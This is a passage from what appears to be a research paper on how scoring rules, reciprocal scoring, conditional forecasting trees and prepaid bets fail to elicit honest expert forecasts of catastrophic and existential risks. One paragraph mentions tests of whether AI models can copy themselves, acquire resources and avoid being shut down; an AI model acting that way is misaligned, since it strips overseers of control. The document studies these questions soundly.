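The method still requires someone to observe the outcome. It also requires each probability to have its own best action, which is untrue of a choice between buying a precaution and doing nothing, since doing nothing is best at both 1% and 10%. The decision-maker would need a finely graded choice, such as how much to spend when each additional unit of protection achieves less than the last. Finally, the expert must judge the payment by the announced lottery. An expert who applies maxmin instead would report 10% for both ends of a 1–10% range, just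 as Schervish and colleagues found for single forecasts.

The expert must also have no outside stake. If the event doesn't depend on the decision, the decision-maker can calculate the lottery payment for an action nobody took and still use maxmin for the real choice. But if an expert who believes 4–10% sets the panel's upper bound and has a stake of s per unit of decision weight, the expert will minimize the cost above minus sf. This raises the upper end of the report by 2s/k and reduces the lower end by s/k. With k = 1 and s = 0.02, the expert reports 2–14%, whereas an expert with an exact credence of 10% and the ordinary squared penalty would report 11%. The exaggeration at the top is four times as large because the two errors partly cancel for most values of α. The decision-maker could deduct the stake, as Boutilier proposed, but would again have to know its size.

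## Why a catastrophe that never resolves cannot discipline its forecasters

Every payment in the previous section required somebody to observe the outcome and pay the expert. With a catastrophe, there may be no outcome to observe or nobody left to observe it, and even a payment that does arrive may come too late to matter. Only some of these problems have remedies.

### When nobody computes a score

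An expert who knows that nobody will ever calculate the score expects the same reward for every report. In effect k is zero, so the distortion s/(2k) has no limit, and an expert with any outside stake will report whatever probability serves that stake best. An expert without a stake has no reason to lie, but also has no reason to put effort into the forecast.

Sometimes a forecast cannot be resolved only because the question is vague. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, objects to forecasts of an economic "collapse" or a climate "disaster" because such events vary in size and nobody has specified how large one must be to count. The question writer can fix this by asking, for example, whether a pandemic will kill at least 10% of humanity before 2100.

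Questions about what would have happened under another policy cannot be resolved objectively, however they are worded. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, want forecasters to estimate how much each proposed policy would reduce a risk. They acknowledge this problem, so they would score forecasters against each other's answers.

### When only survivors can collect

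Human extinction is a well-defined event, but an expert can collect a reward for forecasting it only if it doesn't happen. Under the Brier score, an expert with credence p who reports r then has an expected reward of

−(1 − p)r²,

because the term for the case in which the catastrophe happens has disappeared. This is highest at r = 0, whatever the credence. The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what actually happened, has the same problem. Its expected value is

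(1 − p) ln(1 − r),

which is also highest at zero.

No other formula would help. If only survivors can collect a reward, its expected value is (1 − p)g(r), where p is the expert's probability of catastrophe and g(r) is the payment for a report of r. Changing p scales this value but doesn't change which report maximizes it, so an expert who believes 1% and one who believes 50% have the same best report. Their incentives would differ only if money changed hands before the outcome, as it does in a prepaid bet.

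Scoring of this kind gives experts a reason to understate the risk, while an advocate of precaution wants to overstate it, but the two incentives do not usefully cancel out. Suppose the expert is the only adviser, k is 1 and the outside stake is 0.2. Under ordinary scoring, an expert who believes 1% reports 11% and one who believes 10% reports 20%. If only survivors can collect, the best report is s/(2k(1 − p)), which is 10.1% for the first expert and 11.1% for the second. These reports are so close that the decision-maker learns a good deal about the experts' stakes but almost nothing about what they believe.

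Both incentives encourage an advocate of inaction to report a lower probability. Under the unanimity rule with inaction as the status quo, one member who cared only about the score could block a precaution, even on a panel with no advocates.

*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a comment about the forecasting website Metaculus by a forecaster called Linch. Linch wrote that people had joked about "betting low" on extinction questions because they would get no score if everyone were dead, and hoped that they were only joking. This anecdote does not show how many people actually bet low. The post also lists a Metaculus forecast of 0.3% for extinction, alongside a series of questions that implied a 3.66% or 12.16% chance, depending on the method of aggregation, of losing more than 95% of the population by 2100. Betting low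 cannot easily explain that gap, because the incentive applies to both forecasts, as the few survivors of the second catastrophe would be unlikely to check their scores.

### Rewards due in 2100

At a discount rate of 5%, a reward due in 2100 is worth about 2.7% of its face value today. If an advocate benefits from the decision immediately, the delay effectively divides k by 37. With k = 1 and a stake of 0.01, a sole adviser would exaggerate by half a percentage point if the reward came immediately, but by more than 18 points if it came in 2100.

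A decision-maker can partly solve this by investing the reward, because money that earns 5% a year grows 37-fold by 2100. But most of today's experts will be dead by then, so the reward will influence them only if they care about their heirs or their posthumous reputations.

Delay has a second effect when one answer resolves sooner than the other. Suppose an expert gives weight w₁ to a score that arrives because the catastrophe happened, and weight w₀ to one that arrives because it didn't. The expected penalty is

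w₁p(1 − r)² + w₀(1 − p)r²,

and it is smallest when

r / (1 − r) = (w₁ / w₀) × p / (1 − p).

The expert multiplies the honest odds by w₁/w₀, and does the same under the logarithmic score. Extinction is the case where w₁ is zero. For a catastrophe with survivors, the distortion can instead push the report above the honest probability. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance to a pandemic that could strike only in 2063. The question would resolve "yes" in 2063 if the pandemic struck, but would not resolve "no" until 2100. At a discount rate of 5% a year, w₁/w₀ is about 6, and the expert's best report is 40%.

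Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found a forecaster who reasoned much like this about whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against certain technology companies within four years. The forecaster, who ranked in the top 1% on the platform, wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, whereas a "no" would probably come in five years, when "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions".

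They also found a similar distortion in how some platforms scored forecasts. Those platforms averaged each forecaster's score over the time a question was open, so an early forecast counted for much more if the event happened early and closed the question. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as "no" after a year. The forecaster would score best on average by initially reporting 74%. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a question about nuclear war, asked at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, would have had the same flaw. A platform can fix this flaw by changing its formula, unlike the missing score after extinction.

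The data on ordinary questions fit the theory only loosely. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) examined 28,667 forecasts on 197 events that could be ruled out early but could not happen early, such as Germany winning the 2018 football World Cup. Forecasters had a reason to report low probabilities for these events, and on average they reported lower ones than on questions with a fixed date. The pattern was less clear than for events that could happen early but could not be ruled out early, and most of the questions were about competitions.

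Long delays may also make forecasts less disciplined even when forecasters aren't thinking about rewards. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback falls. But participants who sincerely expect the danger to arrive late could produce the same pattern.

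### Small errors in small probabilities

Even if somebody observes the outcome and pays promptly, an expert who believes 1% and reports 0.1% loses only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 in expected Brier score. If the payment multiplier k is $1,000, that is about eight cents. An expert who believes 50% and reports 50.9% loses the same amount for an error that hardly matters, although reporting 0.1% instead of 1% understates the risk tenfold.

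Under the logarithmic score, the expected loss from reporting 0.1% is

0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014.

This is far larger than 0.000081, but a decision-maker could close that gap by multiplying the Brier reward. The logarithmic score's real advantage is in how it weighs errors against each other, penalizing the tenfold understatement almost 90 times as heavily as the error at 50%.

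Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for questions about existential risk partly for this reason. They also like its infinite penalty for an expert who calls an event impossible that then happens. A forecaster scored by the Brier rule can recover from that mistake. No organizer can enforce an infinite penalty, so they have to cap it or refuse probabilities of exactly zero.

The logarithmic score is also sensitive to errors in recorded outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that such errors can reward forecasters for avoiding probabilities near 0 or 1. If a clerk wrongly records one non-event in a thousand as an event, an expert who believes the probability is one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting about one in a thousand.

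*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes that the Brier and logarithmic scores treat events and non-events alike, and that one can construct proper scores that do not. Honesty is still the best policy under such scores, and they might suit rare events such as earthquakes or volcanic eruptions, where the right forecast may usually be below one in a million.

A more controversial idea is to give up proper scoring and punish underestimates more heavily, because underestimating an existential risk is the worse mistake. By the odds formula above, counting missed catastrophes ten times as heavily would lead an expert who believes the risk is 1% to report 9.2%. Karger and colleagues reject this idea and would collect unbiased forecasts first, then let policymakers decide how cautious to be. They argue that if policymakers ignore every risk below 1%, researchers should educate them instead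 of inflating the forecasts. They also predict that people who consider catastrophe imminent will be the most willing to overestimate, and will insist that their overestimates are sincere.

None of these scores helps with extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the logarithmic score's infinite penalty for calling it impossible. Switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score even strengthens the incentive to understate the risk. If experts are scored only when people survive, one who believes the probability is 10% can expect to gain 0.009 by reporting zero instead under the Brier score, and 0.095 under the logarithmic score.

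### Track records without a catastrophe

A decision-maker might give up on rewards and trust the experts with the best records. But identifying those experts takes many questions when probabilities are small. Suppose each event has a 1% chance of happening, and one forecaster always reports 1% while another always reports 0.1%. Under the Brier score, it takes about 2,000 independent questions before the first forecaster's expected lead is twice its standard deviation. The logarithmic score reduces this only to about 1,100, because under either score the better forecaster gains on the other only when one of the rare events happens.

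Forecasters are calibrated if, for example, 1% of the events to which they give a 1% chance happen. Checking this takes many events, because a 1% forecast for a single event is compatible with either outcome. Weather forecasters have enough data. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) develops tests of whether forecasts of extreme outcomes are reliable and applies them to rainfall in Europe. For the rarest events, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept in *False Dichotomy Alert* that it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated, and that even then the evidence would come from a single run of history.

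The track record of extinction forecasts is misleading. Suppose three forecasters put the risk at 0%, 0.1% and 1% a year for fifty years. Anyone alive to compare them has seen fifty years without an extinction, so their total Brier penalties are 0, 0.00005 and 0.005, and the forecaster who said 0% scores best. If the true risk was 1% a year, there was about a 40% chance that nobody would be left to make the comparison, but any survivors would still rank the forecasters in the same order.

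Ordinary tournaments have a milder form of this problem. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the first 38 questions to resolve from its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also not significantly correlated with their beliefs about long-term risks, so a decision-maker could not have used it to choose between optimists and pessimists.

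Unfinished records can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) considers events that may happen at any time before a deadline. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 1,000 such events a 10% chance of happening within twenty years. After two years, about ten have happened and the other questions are still open. Someone who looked only at the resolved questions would see that every event had happened and conclude that the forecasts were far too low. The remedy is to wait for the deadline, which is 2038 for some earthquake forecasts. Waiting cannot correct the record on extinction, because nobody would be left to record that it had happened.

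### Warnings that people heed

A forecast can also fail to come true because people acted on it. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) point out in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that if people board up their windows and evacuate before a hurricane, a low death toll does not prove the warning wrong. They cite a June 2020 warning by Anthony Fauci, the US infectious disease official, that COVID-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day. They argue that he was describing what might happen if people did nothing, and that nobody should score his statement as a prediction.

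Scoring such warnings anyway would distort them, even if the experts had no outside stake. Suppose a decision-maker takes a fully effective precaution whenever the only adviser reports more than 20%, and then scores the adviser on whether the catastrophe happens. An adviser who believes there is a 10% chance without the precaution expects a Brier penalty of 0.09 for saying so. Reporting just over 20% would prevent the catastrophe and guarantee a penalty of about 0.04. An adviser who believes 60% also does best by reporting just over 20%, because any higher number would increase the penalty. The same is true of every adviser with a credence above 4.2%.

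The decision-maker could instead ask for two probabilities of catastrophe, one with the precaution and one without, and score only the one that matches the choice made. But if the decision-maker buys the precaution, nobody can score the probability of catastrophe without it, which is the forecast that justified the purchase. The lotteries described by Chen and colleagues would let the decision-maker score that forecast only some of the time.

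### Catastrophes with survivors

Several of these difficulties shrink if the catastrophe leaves most people alive. After a pandemic that killed 10% of humanity, there would be plenty of people left to score the forecasts and pay the rewards, if the institutions holding the money also survived. An expert who had a 90% chance of surviving, and who didn't care what happened to the reward if they died, would multiply their honest odds by 0.9. They would report a 10% credence as 9.1%, a much smaller distortion than delay can cause. Such a pandemic would also damage the record of anyone who had called it impossible.

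But a reward for forecasting that pandemic would still arrive decades late, and under the Brier score, the rewards for forecasts of 1% and 0.1% would differ by only cents. And if governments had spent heavily on preventing the pandemic, its absence would not prove the pessimists wrong.

### Taleb and Tetlock on scoring extreme events

Even when somebody can score a forecast, the score may measure the wrong thing. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, has argued this for years against Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose research identified "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The two began as co-authors. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), they distinguished yes-or-no bets from exposures whose size varies, and wrote that most real-world exposures are of the second kind. According to Karger and colleagues, the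 collaboration collapsed partly because Tetlock did not think making institutions more robust could replace estimating probabilities. Robustness is expensive, so somebody has to set priorities.

Taleb's mathematical point concerns the size of a disaster. Let Pₓ be the probability that a disaster kills more than x people. The expected number of deaths from disasters above a threshold K is then

K × P_K + ∫ Pₓ dx, with the integral running from K upwards.

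The first term is the probability multiplied by the threshold. When the threshold is high, the second term is negligible by comparison if extreme disasters are rare enough (a "thin-tailed" distribution), but not if the distribution is "fat-tailed". For a Pareto distribution, a standard fat-tailed model in which Pₓ falls in proportion to x^(−α), the total is α/(α − 1) times the first term. If there is a 1% chance of more than a million deaths, the first term is 10,000, and the total is 20,000 if α is 2 and about 77,000 if α is 1.15.

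Taleb and colleagues put α, the tail exponent, below 1 for pandemic deaths, which makes the expected number of deaths infinite if deaths have no upper limit. Suppose a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing at least a million people. Multiplying those two numbers gives 10,000 expected deaths, but even with α equal to 1 and deaths capped at the world's population of eight billion, the expected total is about 100,000. A forecaster could be exactly right about the 1% without estimating how far deaths might exceed a million, which accounts for most of the expected total. Taleb and colleagues therefore called it a "masquerade" to assess extreme risks through tournaments, and recommended studying the shape of the distribution with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

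Tetlock and colleagues reply that the tournaments were never meant to do this. US intelligence agencies wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organizers chose questions about events they considered 10% to 90% likely. On those questions, the superforecasting program's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than its competitors'. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefits of their methods probably fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

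Tetlock and colleagues also object that precaution depends on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. Taleb and colleagues admit that some claims of risk are frivolous, and identifying those claims requires judging how likely the harm is. Without that judgment, Tetlock and colleagues argue, anybody with a worst-case story could veto a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Under maxmin, an advocate with a single high probability estimate has much the same power.

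In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) deny that the two approaches are complementary. When tails are fat, they argue, a small error in a probability can correspond to an unlimited error in the size of the disaster. They also ask whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Tetlock and colleagues had asked what a prudent president would have done in 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%. Either change matters only if it crosses the threshold for taking some available precaution, and the rise from 1% to 10% is likely to cross more of these thresholds.

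Taleb's argument about size is weakest for extinction. Extinction has the highest possible death toll, so the second term is zero and the probability is exactly what a decision-maker needs, even though no one can score it. The argument is much stronger for pandemics and wars. A panel can partly address it by giving probabilities for several death tolls, as on the severity scales discussed earlier. Forecasts for the lower tolls would sometimes resolve as "yes" and allow a meaningful check, but when tails are very fat, much of the expected loss lies above the highest toll anyone has observed.

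## Scoring forecasters against each other, against short-run events and by prepaid bets

When nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe, an organizer can still reward forecasters for something observable. Forecasters can predict what other forecasters will say, predict an earlier event connected with the catastrophe, or accept a bet in which money changes hands before the catastrophe could happen. Researchers have studied the first two methods mainly as ways to get careful work from people who might otherwise guess. Advocates may already work carefully, so the question with advocates is whether these methods also discourage exaggeration.

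### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong track records and dividing them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close their answer is to the median of the other group's answers. The organizer can pay within days, even if the question concerns the year 2100 or a policy that nobody will adopt.

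In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, including the two that take little effort. But suppose Anna always does the serious modeling, the others know that someone does, and everyone expects serious modeling to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing it too.

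This argument is about laziness, but it applies equally to an advocate. The prize rewards a correct belief about other people's reports, so if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always answers one billion because she wants more spending on pandemics, they can win only by answering one billion too.

In a second model, Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters also care about being close to the truth for its own sake, not only about the prize for being close to the others. A forecaster's best report is then an average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from the others, with the first weighted by how much they care about the truth and the second by the size of the prize. If everyone expects the others to be unbiased, the two are the same and honest reporting is best.

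To add advocates to the model, suppose everyone has the same evidence, both groups have the same makeup, and each advocate has an outside stake of s, which here depends on their own report. If advocates are a minority, the honest members set the median and the advocates exaggerate by s/(2(α + π)), so a larger prize reduces the exaggeration. If advocates are the majority, they set the median and their reports match the target. The prize then has no effect on them, and they exaggerate by s/(2α). The table shows the exaggeration in percentage points for α = 0.1 and s = 0.02.

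| | π = 1 | π = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates in the minority | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Honest members in the majority | 0 | 0 |
| Advocates in the majority | 10 | 10 |
| Honest members in the minority | 9.1 | 9.9 |

When advocates are the majority, raising the prize only makes their honest colleagues exaggerate more.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may misreport if they expect the other group to be biased. Their remedy is to recruit people known for accuracy, who have little reason to suspect each other. This remedy is harder to apply to a panel of specialists, many of whom chose their field because they were worried about the catastrophe.

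Forecasters may also ignore evidence that the other group lacks. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so large teams solve the problem for published evidence but not for something that only one laboratory knows. Friends on opposite teams might also coordinate their answers, which organizers can make harder by keeping membership anonymous. But advocates may not need to talk if their movement has a well-known estimate that each expects the others to report.

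Even without advocates, reciprocal scoring is a poor fit for a decision-maker who wants to know the range of experts' views. Suppose the members of the low panel have credences from 0.1% to 10% and expect the other group's median to be 1%. With α = 0.1 and π = 1, the expert with the highest credence reports 1.8% and the one with the lowest reports 0.9%. The reported range almost disappears, even though the experts' credences haven't changed.

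### The two studies

In the first study, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online in June 2021 and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed checks or gave impossible answers. The participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the oil price and the number of earthquakes. The researchers randomly assigned 423 participants to scoring against the outcome, 428 to reciprocal scoring and 433 to a control group that received prizes at random. In each group, five people could win $100.

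On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.53 under ordinary scoring, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The two scoring methods did not differ significantly from each other, and both did significantly better than the control. On a second measure, which also used the forecasters' estimates of how high or low each quantity might be, ordinary scoring did slightly better than reciprocal scoring (−0.61 against −0.51).

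However, the participants under reciprocal scoring were predicting the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, not each other's, and the superforecasters were themselves competing to be accurate about the outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, therefore considers the setup closer to "proxy scoring", in which a trusted estimate stands in for the outcome. The study shows that people work about as hard to predict a good panel's forecasts as to predict the outcomes themselves. Few participants can have had much interest in influencing a forecast of the temperature in Sydney, and the study does not test what happens when two groups have only each other's forecasts to match.

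The second study, run in the summer of 2020, had two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predict US deaths from COVID-19, first under existing policies and then under 13 alternatives, such as a federal mask mandate. They spent two weeks on the task, working alone for the first four days. Their rankings of the policies by predicted lives saved in 2020 were very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The top-ranked policy combined a mask mandate, mass distribution of masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, and was predicted to save more than 40,000 lives.

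Nobody can check those effects directly, but the forecasts of deaths under existing policies can be compared with the actual counts. The forecasters' median for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the count was just under 379,000. For 2021 their median was about 110,000, and they typically gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Agreement between teams of careful people with the same information is therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

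Of 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by 15% on average. Four said one reason was that the other group might be biased. Seven had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. The forecasters were experienced and had no obvious stake in the answer, but about a third of them still departed from their beliefs because the scoring gave them a reason to.

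### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest use of reciprocal scoring so far is the tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They forecast individually and then in teams, wrote explanations, and could earn money for persuading others. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

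According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. In the 2025 journal version of the results, Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

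The way the organizers asked for estimates may also matter. In an accompanying survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect on tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. But if even a few panel members were as sensitive to the format as the public, it could move the bounds of a range further than most advocates could.

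Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute that, for questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the specialists. The reciprocal score depended on these predictions. This avoids the pull toward the median described above, because participants can give forecasts that differ from the ones they predict. But it gives them almost no incentive for their own forecasts. An advocate could predict everyone else's forecasts carefully, win the prize, and still report 50% as a personal view.

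Among both superforecasters and specialists, participants who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. The table shows median forecasts for AI by 2100.

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best fifth at predicting others (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI specialists (about 30) | 12% | 3% |
| Best fifth at predicting others (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

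These scores are weak grounds for trusting the best predictors and lowering the upper bound to match their forecasts. The last row contains only five people, and Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than specialists at predicting specialists. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so their scores may partly reflect familiarity.

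People with unusual views are also at a disadvantage if they assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, though these participants could still be right about the risk itself. If decision-makers started using these scores to choose whom to trust, an advocate who understood the other side well would score well.

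The tournament's first resolved questions do not help a decision-maker choose between the two groups either. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for specialists answering within their own fields. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI performance, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and specialists were further off on the cost of clean hydrogen and on carbon capture.

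### Short-run indicators and conditional trees

An organizer can also look for events that bear on the catastrophe and whose outcomes will be known soon. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues recommend clusters of such indicators, each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to the others. The Forecasting Research Institute later developed a more formal version, described in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). Experts build a simplified network of questions, chosen for how much their answers would change the probability of a final event.

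The trial involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalists. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) gives the final question, which was whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, and invites the public to forecast it together with the four most informative indicators. Forecasters also say how likely the catastrophe would be if each indicator happened and if it did not. For an indicator I and a catastrophe C, the answers should satisfy

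P(C) = P(I) × P(C if I) + P(not I) × P(C if not I).

Suppose an expert gives an indicator a 20% chance of occurring by 2030, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% if it occurs and 0.25% if it does not. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 1%. An advocate with the same beliefs can report the same 20% for the indicator but raise the two conditional probabilities to 90% and 5%. That makes the overall chance 22%, enough to trigger the precaution under maxmin. The advocate's answers are consistent with each other, and the only one that anyone can score by 2030 is honest. A good record on indicators might even make the exaggerated conditional probabilities more persuasive.

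The tree does constrain the advocate in one way. If the indicator has not happened by 2030, the advocate's own figures imply a risk of 5%, and abandoning them would look bad. The advocate can avoid this by reporting 22% for both links, so that no result could lower the total. That would look suspicious if sincere experts usually expected to learn a lot from indicators, but they may not.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, with a concerned group that gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and a skeptical group that gave 0.12%. The two groups searched together for the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said the initial gap was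 about 25 percentage points and the participants expected the best single question to close it by only about one point.

Much of the disagreement was about how likely powerful AI would be to cause the catastrophe. Karger said that the concerned group gave an 88% chance of AI surpassing humans at nearly all economically relevant tasks by 2100, and the skeptics gave 90%. If AI could cause the catastrophe only after reaching that level, the initial estimates of 25% and 0.1% imply that the chance of catastrophe once it does is about 28% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the skeptics. Both groups could therefore be equally accurate about the arrival of powerful AI even though their estimates of the danger differ 250-fold.

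The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's best questions tended to be about research on making AI safe, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups did want to know whether independent testers would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said that such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance that testers would find this.

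Conditional trees can still help a decision-maker by showing which step an extreme report depends on. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's tree and filling in one's own probabilities. A colleague who did this with the advocate's tree would see that they agreed about the indicator but disagreed about the 90%, and could ask for reasons. However, this check relies on argument, and the advocate loses no money by arguing badly.

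### Prepaid bets

An expert who correctly predicts extinction cannot collect on a bet afterwards, but the other bettor can pay in advance. In the best-known bet of this kind, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 upfront to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI may destroy humanity (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before January 1, 2030. For the purposes of the bet, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date.

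Let p be the probability that Yudkowsky will not have to pay, and i the annual interest rate after inflation. Over 13 years, the bet is fair when

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + i)^13,

or p = 1 − (1 + i)^13 / 2. This is 50% at zero interest, about 35% at 2% and about 17% at 4%. At 5.5% it falls to zero, because an ordinary investment would then double in 13 years. Caplan described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

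At 2% interest, everyone on the low panel should take Caplan's side, so the bet cannot distinguish a credence of 0.1% from one of 10%. Other odds could in theory. But over 13 years, raising the credence from 1% to 10% changes the fair repayment by as much as adding about 0.7 percentage points to the annual interest rate, and few people know their own discount rate that precisely.

A decision-maker could also turn a prepaid bet into a proper score. Ignoring interest, suppose an expert who reports r receives 1,000 × (1 − (1 − r)²) dollars now and 1,000 × (1 − 2r) dollars later if humanity survives. A report of 10% earns $190 now and $800 later, and a report of zero earns nothing now and $1,000 later. An expert with a credence of 10% expects $910 from reporting 10% and $900 from reporting zero, and no other report has a higher expected payment than 10%. This removes the incentive to report zero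 that arises when experts are paid only if humanity survives. An advocate would still exaggerate by s/(2k), as under any squared penalty, with k = 1,000 here.

Borrowing undermines both schemes. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the end of the world either. A pessimist should therefore prefer a bank loan to Caplan's $100 whenever the bank charges less than 5.5% above inflation, however likely extinction is. Under the prepaid score, an expert who reports zero can borrow against the $1,000 due later and have all of it now, while one who reports 10% would have only $990. If experts can borrow freely, reporting zero is again best for everyone.

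In practice people cannot borrow without limit, but anyone who lends to a pessimist through such a bet runs the same risk of not being repaid as a bank does. A pessimist has little reason to save for a date they do not expect to see. At 2% interest, even someone certain of survival should refuse Caplan's side if the chance of being repaid is below about 65%. Security would help, but a pessimist who has to lock up $200 until 2030 to receive $100 now has less to spend before the end, when the bet was meant to give them more.

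These problems came up in a larger bet in 2024. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes how a doubter gave €10,000 at Colbourn's request to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. If Colbourn or any heir is alive at the end of 2027, they owe the doubter €20,000, adjusted for inflation. Over this shorter period, the fair probability at 2% interest is about 46%. Colbourn had been told that a contract with his house as collateral would probably be unenforceable, so the doubter relied largely on Colbourn's reputation. The doubter expected to receive about 90% of the bet's potential benefits.

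Colbourn said he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, though the rate might rise. At that rate, a loan of €10,000 would have cost him about €14,200 to repay, nearly €6,000 less than he would owe if he lost the bet. He gave his main motive as signalling how seriously he took the danger, and he also thought money for PauseAI was worth far more in 2024 than in 2028. Nothing suggests he was insincere, since he put the chance of not having to repay at about 50%. But someone with the same motives who put that chance much lower could have made the same bet.

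Yudkowsky had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and he made this bet because he wanted to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". An advocate who gives the end of the world a 10% probability would expect to lose about $39 by taking Yudkowsky's side at 2% interest, which is a small amount for being able to claim publicly to have bet on it.

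Bets on extinction have mostly stayed small. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced his second, with Colbourn, for $250 now against an inflation-adjusted $500 by 2030. People stake more on events after which both sides can collect. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets $60,000 against $240,000 on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Ignoring interest, the bet breaks even at a probability of 20%. But growth is only an indicator, so an advocate could win the bet and still exaggerate the link between rapid growth and catastrophe.

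Larger bets on extinction would make exaggeration more expensive but also more effective. Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 because he thought a small sum would not have the same impact.

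## Evidence on whether experts exaggerate

An expert who could gain by misreporting may still report honestly, partly because of the obstacles mentioned earlier, such as not knowing what the others will report. Dietrich and List also note that lying puts an expert's reputation at greater risk after the panel has discussed the question, because colleagues have by then heard the expert's view.

### What would count as evidence

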